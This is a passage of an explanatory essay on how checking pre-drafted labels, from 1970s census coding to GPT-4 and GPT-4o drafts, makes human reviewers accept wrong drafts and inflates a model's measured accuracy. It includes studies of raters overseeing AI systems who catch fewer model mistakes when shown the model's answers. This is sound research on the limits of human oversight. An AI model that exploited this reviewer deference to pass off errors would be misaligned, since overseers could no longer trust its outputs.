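Harris and French treat 4.27% as the best estimate of the production coders' true error rate. The independent expert had originally marked 5.37% of the production coders' codes as wrong, but she was mistaken about some of them. When the two experts disagreed, Harris and French looked at the other four coders and counted an expert as mistaken if at least three of them agreed against her. This removed 303 of the errors the independent expert had marked. But the four coders included the production coder and the dependent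 verifier, who had seen the production coder's codes. A mistake these two shared could therefore count against an expert who was right, so the true rate may be somewhat above 4.27%.

The lowest estimate, 3.05%, came from a system in which an expert settles differences between two coders. The study's adjudicator coded every certificate, but in such a system she would see only the codes on which the production coder and the sample coder disagreed. There were 2,055 of these, and she attributed 852 errors in them to the production coder. Over all the codes, she found errors in 4.11%. About a quarter of the errors she found were therefore in codes on which the two coders agreed, which she would not normally have reviewed.

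Seeing earlier codes made even the experts more lenient. After adjustment for their own mistakes, they put the production coders' error rate at 4.27% when they saw no earlier codes and at 3.60%, about a sixth lower, when they did. The gap was wider before the adjustment, at 5.37% against 4.11%. The same six experts judged the same certificates both ways, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the gap.

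### An accurate total from the wrong errors

The dependent verifier's 3.67% is 86% of 4.27%, and a reader might conclude that she caught 86% of the errors. She actually caught 69%. An estimated error rate counts every charge she made, including charges against codes that were right. Harris and French compared her charges with the 1,180 errors behind the 4.27% figure:

| | Production code was right | Production code was wrong |
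|---|---:|---:|
| Verifier left it alone | about 26,100 | 369 |
| Verifier charged an error | 357 | 811 |

The checker missed 369 of the 1,180 errors, an undercorrection rate of 31%. She also marked 357 correct codes as errors. This was an overcorrection rate of only about 1.3%, but there were so many correct codes that the false errors almost equaled the missed ones in number. In total she marked 1,168 codes as errors, or 4.24% of all codes, before the adjustment that lowered the rate to 3.67%. Her checking would have seemed nearly perfect to anyone who saw only the 4.24%.

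Harris and French were surprised that their verifier made so many false charges, because verifiers in earlier studies had made hardly any. If she had caught the same 811 errors without making false charges, her estimated error rate would have been 2.9%. If she had missed half the errors, in line with the Swedish rule of thumb, it would have been 2.1%. A low error rate from dependent verification can therefore come from good coding or from poor checking.

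They give two reasons to think that the dependent verifiers did better in the study than they would have in ordinary work. First, the verifiers knew that they were working on a special project and that others would analyze their work, whereas in 1973 hardly anybody had reviewed the verifiers' decisions. Second, they had no output targets. In 1973 the Center had paid significant cash awards for high output, and a verifier had to retype a record only if she changed it, so agreeing was the quickest way to earn more. Even so, the verifiers in the study missed 31% of the errors. Earlier studies had found that dependent verifiers miss between 30% and 70%, depending on how hard the coding is.

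The other reason is a difference in the rules, which Harris and French discovered only after the fieldwork. In 1973, a verifier who preferred one acceptable code to another could change it without counting an error against the production coder. In the study, she could enter only one set of codes, and every difference counted as an error. Harris and French estimated the effect from the adjudicating expert's work, where allowing her second choices would have removed 156 errors. Subtracting those from the 1,168 errors the verifier counted gives the 3.67%.

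### How many errors did the majority vote miss?

The three-way vote also underestimated the error rate, putting it at 3.75%. All three coders agreed on 25,521 codes, two agreed on 2,556, and all three differed on 194. In the split votes, the independent expert agreed with only the outvoted coder 17.6% of the time. In each of these cases, the vote counted that coder's correct code as an error and missed the other two coders' errors.

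Some staff had complained that weak coders were outvoting good ones. Harris and French checked this by separating out the five coders whose lots most often failed. When two of these weaker coders outvoted a good one, the expert agreed with only the good coder in 27% of cases, compared with 16% when two good coders outvoted a third. The complaint was partly justified, but even two weak coders who agreed were usually right.

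By a rough calculation from the study's tables, the vote missed about a third of the errors, roughly the same share as the dependent verifier. Across all three coders, it correctly charged about 2,300 errors. It failed to charge about 900 in split votes where the outvoted coder was right, and about 250 more where at least two coders agreed on a wrong code and nobody had the right one.

In the study, dependent verifiers who could see the draft did about as well as a vote among independent coders who could not, so it doesn't show that independent coding always catches more. The verifiers were ten of the best coders, working without time pressure and knowing that somebody would review their work, while the independent coders were ordinary staff working at their usual pace. Harris and French doubt that an office could keep up the verifiers' conditions in daily work. Offices often choose dependent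 verification because they are short of time, and paying someone to review the verifiers would cancel much of the saving.

The two methods miss different errors, however, since only a dependent verifier can inherit a mistake from the draft.

### When two codes are both acceptable

Judging coders by majority vote means assuming that each condition has one right code. If the handwriting is poor or the instructions are vague, two codes may be acceptable. If one coder then chooses the first and the other two choose the second, the computer records an error for the coder who was outvoted, although she hasn't made one.

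Harris and French measured how often this might happen by letting the experts enter more than one set of codes for a certificate. At least one expert did so for 684 of the 8,973 certificates, or 7.6%. These certificates had an average of 4.4 conditions, compared with 3.0. All three original coders agreed on only 75% of the codes for these certificates, compared with 92% for the others.

The experts rarely agreed about which certificates were ambiguous. Both entered several sets of codes for only 114 of the 684. That is far more than the 18 or so that would overlap if each had picked her certificates at random, but for the other five-sixths, one expert saw several acceptable sets of codes and the other saw only one.

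Counting acceptable codes as errors had a fairly small effect on the error rates. In 148 of the 2,556 split votes, the independent expert accepted both the majority's code and the outvoted coder's. If the production coder was the one outvoted in a third of these, they account for about 50 of the roughly 1,040 errors attributed to production coders by the vote, or one in twenty. The problem is larger on difficult certificates. Where at least one expert had entered several sets of codes, the independent expert accepted both codes in 20% of the split votes.

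Ambiguity also complicates the evidence against checking. On the certificates where the adjudicating expert allowed several sets of codes, she accepted both of the codes she had been shown in 61% of the places where they differed. The independent expert, who had seen neither code, accepted both in 32% of such places on the certificates where she herself allowed several sets. The two groups of certificates overlap only in part, but Harris and French conclude that seeing the alternatives influenced the adjudicating expert at least somewhat. She may have been too easily persuaded, or the codes may have reminded her of a legitimate reading she would have overlooked. Under a reference standard with only one code per item, both cases count as missed errors.

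### From clerks' codes to machine drafts

A team that checks machine drafts can also get a plausible error rate even when it has identified the wrong errors. The incentives are also similar to those in the 1973 coding room, since accepting a draft is usually quicker than changing it and many projects pay by the item.

Lyberg also makes a calculation about clerks that applies to models. Suppose one group of coders gets 10% of codes wrong and another gets 20% wrong, and verifiers from either group miss half of the errors. Usually the weaker group codes and the better group verifies, which leaves 10% of the codes wrong. If the groups swap jobs, only 5% are wrong. By the same reasoning, halving a model's error rate reduces the final error rate as much as halving the share of errors that its checkers miss. This is only true if the checkers' miss rate stays the same, and it may not, because the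 errors that a better model still makes could be harder to spot.

The miss rates don't carry over to model-drafted labels, because a model makes different errors from a clerk. The Center had about 26 coders, each with her own habits, so one coder's misreading of an instruction affected only her lots. A model that misapplies an instruction will usually do so throughout the dataset. Lyberg notes that scattered errors tend to cancel out in overall totals, while systematic ones can seriously distort them. The same number of missed errors could therefore do more damage when they all come from one model.

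The verifiers also knew whose work they were judging. At the Center, error rates went into a coder's performance evaluation, so a verifier might have hesitated to charge a colleague with an error in a doubtful case. Checkers have no colleague to protect when a model drafts the labels, which could make them stricter. But they may also trust a model more than they would trust a colleague, and experiments with clerks can't show which effect is larger.

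## What changes when a language model writes the draft?

Language models can draft labels for almost any text, so researchers have begun to repeat the census offices' comparison, with some people labeling from scratch and others seeing a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports one such comparison, with 410 crowdworkers and hypotheses registered beforehand.

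### Twenty labels for a conversation

The crowdworkers labeled 200 excerpts of about 100 words each from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Community workers had created 20 labels for these conversations, such as "Family & Friends" for people who mentioned those close to them as a reason to get vaccinated. The crowdworkers selected every label that applied to an excerpt, which could be several or none. Each person worked on only one version of the task, and five people labeled each excerpt in each version.

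In the control version, annotators saw no suggestions. In two others, a line under the excerpt listed GPT-4's labels, introduced as "Suggested tags" in one and "Suggested tags from AI" in the other. Annotators still had to select each label themselves. In the fourth, the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels among the options in advance. The researchers also tried suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and repeated part of the experiment on conversations from Boston with a different set of 41 labels.

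The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that reached each level of support, measured by how many of the five annotators applied the same label to the same excerpt. The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions.

| Annotators who applied the label | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions in view |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
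| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% came from the version with highlighted labels. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI had little effect on how often they accepted them or how helpful they found them. This doesn't show whether people trust a model more than a colleague, because nobody saw suggestions attributed to a person, and those who read only "Suggested tags" may have guessed that a program had produced them.

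The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators took 54.3 seconds per excerpt with no suggestions, 66.2 with highlighted labels, 78.0 or 78.8 with GPT-4's labels as text, and 91.1 with Llama's. Annotators who saw suggestions also had to rate them after each excerpt, which accounts for some of the difference. The rating was one multiple-choice question, which might explain the whole 12-second gap for highlighted labels but probably not the 24-second gap for GPT-4's text labels. The text versions gave annotators more to read and still left them all the clicking, so it is hard to see how they could have saved time.

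People who saw suggestions for the New York excerpts said they understood the task better and felt more confident in their answers. But they did no better on test questions hidden among the excerpts. Annotators across all versions failed these questions 11.6% of the time.

### Scoring a model against its own drafts

Developers often use human labels to measure how well a model labels. For tasks where an item can have several labels, a common measure is F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the reference standard also contains, and recall is the share of the reference standard's labels that the model found. Then

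F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1, and it is high only if both shares are high.

The label "Basing decisions on data" shows how suggestions can change this score. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators applied it to 4 of the 200 excerpts. Judging from the published scores, GPT-4 had suggested it for 18, including those 4, which gives a recall of 4/4, a precision of 4/18 and an F1 of 0.36. Among annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, a majority applied the label to 19 excerpts, apparently including 15 of GPT-4's 18. Measured against these labels, the same GPT-4 suggestions had a recall of 15/19, a precision of 15/18 and an F1 of 0.81.

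Averaged over all 20 labels, GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. The same comparison for Llama gave 0.44 and 0.79. The change in the labels would also matter to a health department that only wanted to know why people got vaccinated. Unassisted annotators applied "Basing decisions on data" much less often than "Getting back to normal", but annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions applied the two equally often.

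Using checked labels as the reference standard can inflate the drafting model's measured accuracy. Suppose a model drafts one topic for each of 1,000 headlines and gets 800 right. Annotators accept all the right drafts and 80 of the 200 wrong ones, and correct the rest. Against the checked labels, the model scores 88%, when its true accuracy is 80%. The extra 8 points are the share of drafts that were wrong (20%) multiplied by the undercorrection rate (40%). The model's score is just the share of drafts that annotators accepted, so it would have been 100% if they had accepted every draft unread.

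A reference standard made from one model's drafts can understate the accuracy of other models. Suppose a second model also gets 800 headlines right, but its mistakes fall on a different 200. It has the right topic for the 80 headlines where annotators accepted the first model's mistake, but the reference standard counts it as wrong on all of them. The second model therefore scores 72% and the first 88%, although they are equally accurate. A model that shared the first one's mistakes would score too high. Shared mistakes could be common, since GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (an F1 of 0.62) than either did with the unassisted annotators.

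Schroeder and colleagues note that nobody recommends evaluating a model on labels it has influenced. They are concerned about projects where people review a model's labels and the reviewed labels are then treated as human judgement. A better model drafts fewer wrong labels for reviewers to accept, so the inflation in measured performance should shrink as models improve (the GPT-4 version in this experiment dates from November 2023). But the differences between good models are small, so even a little inflation could change which one scores higher.

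### Were the unassisted labels any better?

The experiment had no expert reference standard, so we can tell that suggestions shifted the labels, but not how much of the shift was error. People who consider 20 labels for every excerpt can easily overlook some, and the majority rule drops any label that only two of the five annotators noticed. In the excerpts that gained the label "Basing decisions on data", the speakers may have talked about data, and GPT-4's suggestion may have drawn the annotators' attention to it. Or GPT-4 may have applied the label too loosely and the annotators followed.

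Schroeder and colleagues have released their annotations, which would allow a partial test. If GPT-4's suggestions mainly reminded people of labels that belonged, Llama should also score better against the GPT-4-assisted labels than against the unassisted ones. Pure copying would also raise Llama's score, but only up to 0.62, its agreement with GPT-4, so a higher score would be hard to explain by copying alone. Experts could test this more directly by labeling from scratch the excerpts on which the assisted and unassisted majorities differ.

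It is also unclear how far the result applies to the interfaces that annotation teams use. The 0.79 comes from one of the text versions, in which annotators could choose any label and saw suggestions beside the options. Taking a suggestion required as many clicks as choosing the same label unprompted. Only the highlighted version comes close to check-and-correct, and none of the versions was an accept-or-reject check. Annotators unanimously chose suggested labels more often when the labels were highlighted than when they were shown as text, so the inflation could be larger in a check-and-correct interface.

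### Four policy experts

Crowdworkers may be easier to sway than specialists. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) ran a small experiment in which four experts in international policy labeled transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. A transcript had about 44 paragraphs, and each paragraph could have any of 20 topics. Each expert labeled one transcript from scratch and another with GPT-4's topics already marked, which they could keep or correct. Two experts started with the suggestions and two without. For each of the four transcripts, one expert worked from scratch and another worked with the suggestions.

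Annotators' agreement with GPT-4 averaged 0.44 when they labeled from scratch and 0.72 when they had its suggestions, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4's precision was 44.0% against the unassisted labels and 71.4% against the assisted ones, and its recall was 57.7% and 79.5%, respectively. These averages correspond to F1 scores of about 0.50 and 0.75, which are close to the crowdworkers' results.

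The paper's p-value is about one in a hundred trillion, but it was calculated by treating the 176 paragraphs per condition as separate pieces of evidence, when only four people made the decisions. The consistency of the result is more informative: agreement with GPT-4 was higher with suggestions for all four experts and on all four transcripts. Even if suggestions made no difference, agreement would be higher for all four people about one time in 16.

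Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts worked much faster with suggestions, averaging 225 words a minute instead of 96. These averages cover three experts, because interruptions spoiled the fourth's timings. One was only 1.2 times as fast with suggestions, and another was 3.8 times as fast.

Without suggestions, the crowdworkers got through roughly 110 words a minute, so the two groups started from similar speeds. The experts may have sped up partly because they could keep a suggested topic by leaving it alone, but highlighted labels also spared the crowdworkers some work without making them faster. The experts may have checked less. Their rate of 225 words a minute is close to ordinary silent reading, which leaves little time to consider 20 topics for each paragraph, and the fastest expert reached 330.

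GPT-4 also influenced which topics the experts thought of. In an earlier stage, two of them drew up a list of topics while looking at GPT-4's list of 22, and the other two worked without seeing it. The first pair mostly merged and deleted GPT-4's topics, leaving 12, while the second pair came up with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, which included five topics that GPT-4 had missed.

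### Editing GPT-4o's judgements at TREC

TREC is an annual evaluation of search technology run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024, research teams entered systems that answer a question and cite a web passage for each sentence of the answer. NIST's assessors judged whether the passage supported the sentence fully, partly or not at all. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) report in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that assessors judged 6,742 sentence-passage pairs from scratch. For another 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw the judgement of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and could change it.

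Assessors and GPT-4o gave the same judgement on 56% of pairs from scratch and on 72% when assessors could see GPT-4o's answer. The published counts also allow a breakdown by what GPT-4o had answered:

| GPT-4o's judgement | Assessors agreed, from scratch | Assessors agreed, draft in view |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

Agreement rose most for "partial support", the middle grade. Seeing the draft had no visible effect on the sharpest disagreements. When GPT-4o answered "full support", assessors answered "no support" about 13% of the time, whether or not they saw the draft.

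The two conditions covered different topics (22 labeled from scratch and 14 with drafts), and some topics are easier to judge than others. Part of the 16-point rise could therefore come from the topics rather than the drafts.

The study also gives evidence on whether unassisted labels are better. Another person judged 537 of the disagreements from scratch. This person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of the disagreements on topics that assessors had judged from scratch, and with the assessor in 31%. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. These trained assessors had only three grades to choose from, so Schroeder and colleagues' annotators, who had 20 labels, may well have missed some that applied.

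On the topics with drafts, every disagreement came from an assessor overruling GPT-4o. The independent judge preferred GPT-4o's answer in 52% of these cases, the assessor's in 37%, and neither in the rest. By the judge's assessment, about half of the corrections were overcorrections, and editing made the labels slightly worse overall. That is one person's opinion on a task where people often disagree. The judge also reviewed only disagreements, so nobody rechecked the 72% of pairs on which assessors had accepted the draft, and the undercorrection rate is unknown.

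*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes a closer comparison from the same evaluation. Assessors graded each passage's relevance to a search topic from 0 to 3. For 59 topics, GPT-4o first removed the passages it graded 0. Assessors then graded the remaining passages for 29 of these topics without seeing GPT-4o's grades. For the other 30, they received the passages grouped by GPT-4o's grade and knew each group's grade. Apart from the topics, the only difference was whether assessors saw the grades.

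The researchers ranked 77 search systems twice, once with GPT-4o's grades and once with the assessors'. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When systems were ranked on individual topics by a standard measure of their top 20 results, τ averaged 0.62 if assessors couldn't see GPT-4o's grades and 0.72 if they could. This means the rankings agreed on about 81% and 86% of pairs. The difference fits the idea that assessors grade more like the model when they can see its grades, but with only about 30 topics in each condition, it could easily be chance.

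The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers averaged each system's scores over all topics. On the same measure, τ was 0.89 with hidden grades and 0.87 with visible ones. It was also 0.89 for 27 topics that assessors graded entirely by hand. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that adding people to the process has no obvious benefit over using GPT-4o alone.

That conclusion holds when the grades are used to rank systems, but it may not hold for the grades themselves. If visible grades make assessors slightly more lenient towards every system's passages, all the scores rise and the order stays the same. But a team using the grades as training data needs each one to be right.

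### When the model is right and when it is wrong

Researchers need items with known answers to tell helpful drafts from harmful ones, because agreement with the model doesn't show whether a label is correct. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) used such items in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* to compare three screens, which showed annotators no model output, a language model's label, or the label with the model's explanation.

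According to a summary by Megagon Labs, the research laboratory behind the study, when the model was right, people who saw its label were more accurate than people who saw no label, and those who also saw an explanation were more accurate still. When the model was wrong, seeing its label made people less accurate, and adding an explanation made no difference. Overall, people who saw both labels and explanations were the most accurate at judging how two sentences relate logically, but accuracy at judging the stance a text takes was similar whether people saw labels, labels with explanations, or neither.

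Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that these effects on right and wrong drafts can nearly cancel out. The study had 416 raters and 3,957 items, with tasks that involve overseeing AI systems, such as spotting lies or unsafe plans. Raters worked either unaided or with one of two kinds of help. In one, they saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit. Three raters judged each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

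| | Unaided | With help |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Candidate answers from Sonnet** | | |
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| **Answers filled in by Gemini** | | |
| All items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Raters with help corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes, although help made little difference to accuracy across all items. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, and its help raised accuracy on those by 7.3 points. On the 34.7% it got wrong, its help lowered accuracy by 16.1 points. The net effect is 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, or a loss of about 0.8 points. With the same gain and loss, Sonnet would have to be right on about 69% of items for its help to break even.

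The candidate answers appeared in random order, and raters couldn't tell which one was Sonnet's top answer. Even so, when the top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another. Both rates are lower than random picking would have produced.

Gemini's help, called "iterative subtask delegation", was closer to check-and-correct than the name suggests. It was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on a dataset of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

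Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational and do not claim that the help caused the differences. Their split between right and wrong drafts is also approximate, because they classified items by whether each model got them right when it answered alone, and raters did not always see that answer. On two datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters.

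### Choosing the better of two answers

Developers train chat assistants partly on preference data. A rater reads two answers to the same question and chooses the better one, and the assistant learns to produce answers like those raters prefer. A language model can also make the first choice, which the rater then confirms or reverses. None of these experiments tested whether seeing the model's choice changes the rater's, so the likely effect has to be inferred from other tasks.

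The closest evidence on verdicts comes from fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. One group worked unaided, and nine others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output, such as its search results, reasoning or verdict. Each group had about 72 people. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure of its verdict. It was right on only about 60% of them.

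When the AI was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct 84% to 86% of the time, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, unaided raters were correct 61.5% of the time. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than that, as did raters who saw its verdict with a confidence score.

Showing only the AI's verdict, the closest match to a plain draft label, also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the drop was not statistically significant. The AI was wrong on only about 110 of the 280 sentences, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

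Raters did best when they saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence but no verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not fall when the AI was wrong. But in a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate overall.

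Whether a sentence is accurate doesn't depend on the rater's opinion, but with preference data, that opinion is often what developers want to record. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than an AI about human preferences. If so, a displayed verdict that changes a rater's mind can spoil the data even when nobody could call the new choice a mistake. The exception is when one answer is better for a reason the rater overlooked, such as a bug in a piece of code, and the verdict draws attention to it.

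A model's verdict could sway raters less on preferences than on topic labels. Reversing a choice between two answers takes one click, the same as confirming it, and the rater doesn't have to search a list for a replacement. But comparing two long answers takes a lot of reading, and a rater can skip most of it by trusting the verdict.

Machine-drafted preference labels can also inflate a model's score. Many developers use a language model as an automatic judge of answers and test it by measuring how often people agree with it. Suppose raters who work from scratch make the same choice as the judge on 70% of pairs. If seeing the judge's verdict changes their choice on a third of the rest, agreement rises to 80%, which overstates how well the judge matches human raters. An assistant trained on these labels would also learn more of the judge's preferences. If the judge favors long answers, for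 example, the assistant's answers will tend to become longer, even though the raters might have chosen the shorter ones on their own.

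## Which wrong drafts are accepted, and why?

The wrong drafts that annotators accept tend to be borderline errors, such as the label Technology for a story about a chipmaker's share price. An annotator may accept one because she asks only whether the label is right, which is easier than deciding which label is best. She may also accept it because rejecting it takes more effort, because the draft or its source has changed her mind, or because errors are so rare that she has stopped looking for them. These causes can act together, but they need different remedies. For example, a quicker way to enter corrections won't help if the annotator finds the draft acceptable.

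### More than one acceptable label

The headline "Minister opens chip factory" could go under Politics, Economy or Technology, and the guidelines may not specify which. If 100 annotators labeled it from scratch, perhaps 35 would choose Technology, 40 Economy and 25 Politics. But 70 of the same 100 might call Technology acceptable if asked. Annotators checking a draft of "Technology" would then accept it twice as often as they would have chosen it themselves, even though the draft changed nobody's opinion. A draft of "Economy" might be accepted just as often.

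Majority votes widen the gap. If five of these annotators label the headline from scratch, at least three choose Technology about 24% of the time, but if five check the draft, at least three accept it about 84% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues compared the two questions in 2020 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They gathered about 14 possible labels for each photograph: its official label and the top predictions of ten image classifiers. Annotators then judged separately whether the photograph contained the object each label named, the same question ImageNet's creators had asked. For nearly 40% of the photographs, annotators selected another label at least as often as the official one.

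Some of those extra labels were correct, because more than a fifth of the photographs showed objects from two or more classes. But annotators often selected several labels, sometimes as many as ten, when they saw only one object.

New annotators then saw the most popular labels for each photograph side by side and picked one for each object. Far fewer labels were now chosen by at least two people. Allowing only one label per object guarantees part of this drop, though annotators could still have spread their votes over many labels. Their majority choice for the main object matched the official label on only about 80% of the photographs. In about a third of the mismatches, the photograph showed several objects, and the official label described one that annotators didn't consider the main object.

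*Are we done with ImageNet?*, from the same year, describes a second relabeling, by researchers at Google Brain and DeepMind. They found that the original labels were no longer the best predictors of the new ones, and that recent classifiers improved much less when measured against the new labels. This suggests that some of the apparent progress came from learning the quirks of the original labels.

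The change of question may not explain the whole result of the ImageNet comparison. Tsipras and colleagues call the yes-or-no version "somewhat leading", and seeing the name of one terrier breed might persuade an annotator that she is looking at that breed. Separating the effect of the question from the effect of the suggested name takes a different experiment, described below.

### When a correction isn't worth the effort

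Suppose an annotator considers accepting a wrong label as bad as spending 10 units of effort, and correcting a draft takes 3 units. If she thinks the draft has a probability *p* of being wrong, accepting it carries an expected loss of 10*p* units. If she considers only her own interests, she will correct it only when *p* is above 30%. If a correction takes 0.5 units instead, she will correct it whenever *p* is above 5%. She would therefore accept a draft that she thinks has a 20% chance of being wrong on a screen where corrections take 3 units, but correct it on one where they take 0.5.

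Most of the errors accepted for this reason are borderline. An annotator who is certain that a draft is wrong will correct it whichever number of units a correction uses up, as long as wrong labels matter enough to her. But a wrong label may matter much less to her than to the project. If the team audits one label in ten and she loses the 10 units only when an auditor catches the mistake, she loses 1 unit on average for each wrong label. If each correction uses up 3 units, she is better off correcting nothing, even drafts she knows are wrong.

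Annotators may accept a wrong draft because accepting it takes less effort than correcting it. Labeling from scratch mostly avoids this problem, because no label is much easier to enter than the others, though annotators may still read carelessly. A team that uses drafts can make correcting easier by offering the most likely alternatives as buttons, or it can make accepting take more effort, for instance by asking annotators to mark the words that support the draft.

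### How a draft changes the judgement

The crowdworker experiment by Schroeder and colleagues is good evidence that drafts can change what annotators choose. Annotators were far more likely to choose GPT-4's labels when they saw them suggested as text. The question and the number of clicks were the same with or without suggestions, so neither can explain the difference.

Deferring to a draft can be reasonable. Suppose an annotator's own reading leaves her 60% sure that a draft is wrong, but she knows that the model is right nine times in ten. If her reading and the model's record are independent evidence, the odds that the draft is right are 9 × (40/60), or 6 to 1, and she should accept it. However, the model is probably right less often on the items she finds hard, so relying on its average record makes her too trusting on those items. Deferring also makes her label less useful as a check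 on the model, because the label then mostly repeats the model's output.

An annotator may also be influenced by who is said to have produced a draft. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise that already had a score of 5 out of 10, and entered the score she thought it deserved. The 5 was too low in the harsh version, where four of the student's five answers were correct and the fair score was 8, and too high in the lenient version, where only one was correct and the fair score was 2. The exercise came with a list that marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so the teacher didn't need to check the answers herself. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system.

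When the score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair score, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.59 points away. About half of the original 3-point error remained in both groups. Using a regression, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger, though the two averages differ by only 14%. When the score was too lenient, the stated source made no significant difference.

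So people don't automatically defer to anything labeled as AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect on harsh scores to teachers' views of how able and responsible the grader was. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers, on average, rated the AI less favorably than the colleague in both versions. The experiment had no group that graded without seeing a score, so we can't tell from it how far seeing the 5 moved teachers' scores towards it, whatever its source.

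### When errors are rare

A checker whose drafts are 98% right has to find one wrong draft in fifty, and people are bad at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects, like an X-ray of a suitcase. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who keep answering "no tool" correctly start to give up each search sooner.

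A checker who sees mostly right drafts is like someone searching for a rare target, because she seldom meets a wrong draft and almost always answers "accept". Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare, people are usually less likely to find them but also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. A checker who did the same would change fewer right drafts but accept more wrong ones.

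One remedy is an undo button. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar search with 20 people, half of whom could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table shows the share of tools each group missed.

| Displays with a tool | No way to correct | Could correct the last answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
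| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People who could correct their answers initially missed about as many rare tools (27%) as people who couldn't, but then reversed most of those mistakes. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often noticed the tool but answered too quickly. The searches took less than three seconds on average, so this finding applies better to very quick checks, such as accepting or rejecting a box around an object, than to labeling an article after reading it for a minute.

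An undo button can't help an annotator who never noticed the error. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked people to look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether the person had just been thinking about the search or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses among people with the rarer target. Mind wandering was self-reported and can't be randomly assigned, so the link may not be wholly causal. If the explanation is right, shorter sessions and more varied work should help more than a bonus or a sterner warning.

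Rarity doesn't always raise the miss rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible to it. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which low prevalence did not increase misses even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Cox contrasts the low-prevalence effect with "prevalence-induced concept change", in which people expand a category to include doubtful cases as clear ones become rare. A checker who rarely sees a bad draft might therefore start to reject slightly imperfect ones.

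None of these experiments involved draft labels, but we can roughly apply the figures for people who couldn't correct themselves to 1,000 drafts. If 10% of the drafts are wrong and the checker misses 19% of those, 19 wrong labels remain. If a better model gets only 2% wrong and the checker misses 31% of those, about 6 remain, compared with about 4 if her miss rate had stayed at 19%. The better model still gives the cleaner dataset, but checking removes a smaller share of its errors.

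Checkers may also be more likely to miss an error if it is of a rare kind. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognize. Still, a checker who often sees Economy stories mislabeled as Technology could become good at catching that mistake but miss the one story that the model has wrongly labeled Sport.

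### Ten emissions tables

Beck and colleagues tested the effects of effort, first impressions and attitudes to AI in a single experiment. Participants checked greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as AI output but wrote the drafts by hand so that they could choose the errors, which they modeled on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables.

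All 2,784 crowdworkers checked the same ten tables. Beck and colleagues always showed the same three first, to create a good or bad impression of the AI, so they calculated accuracy only from the other seven, which followed in random order. Four of those seven had wrong drafts and three had right ones.

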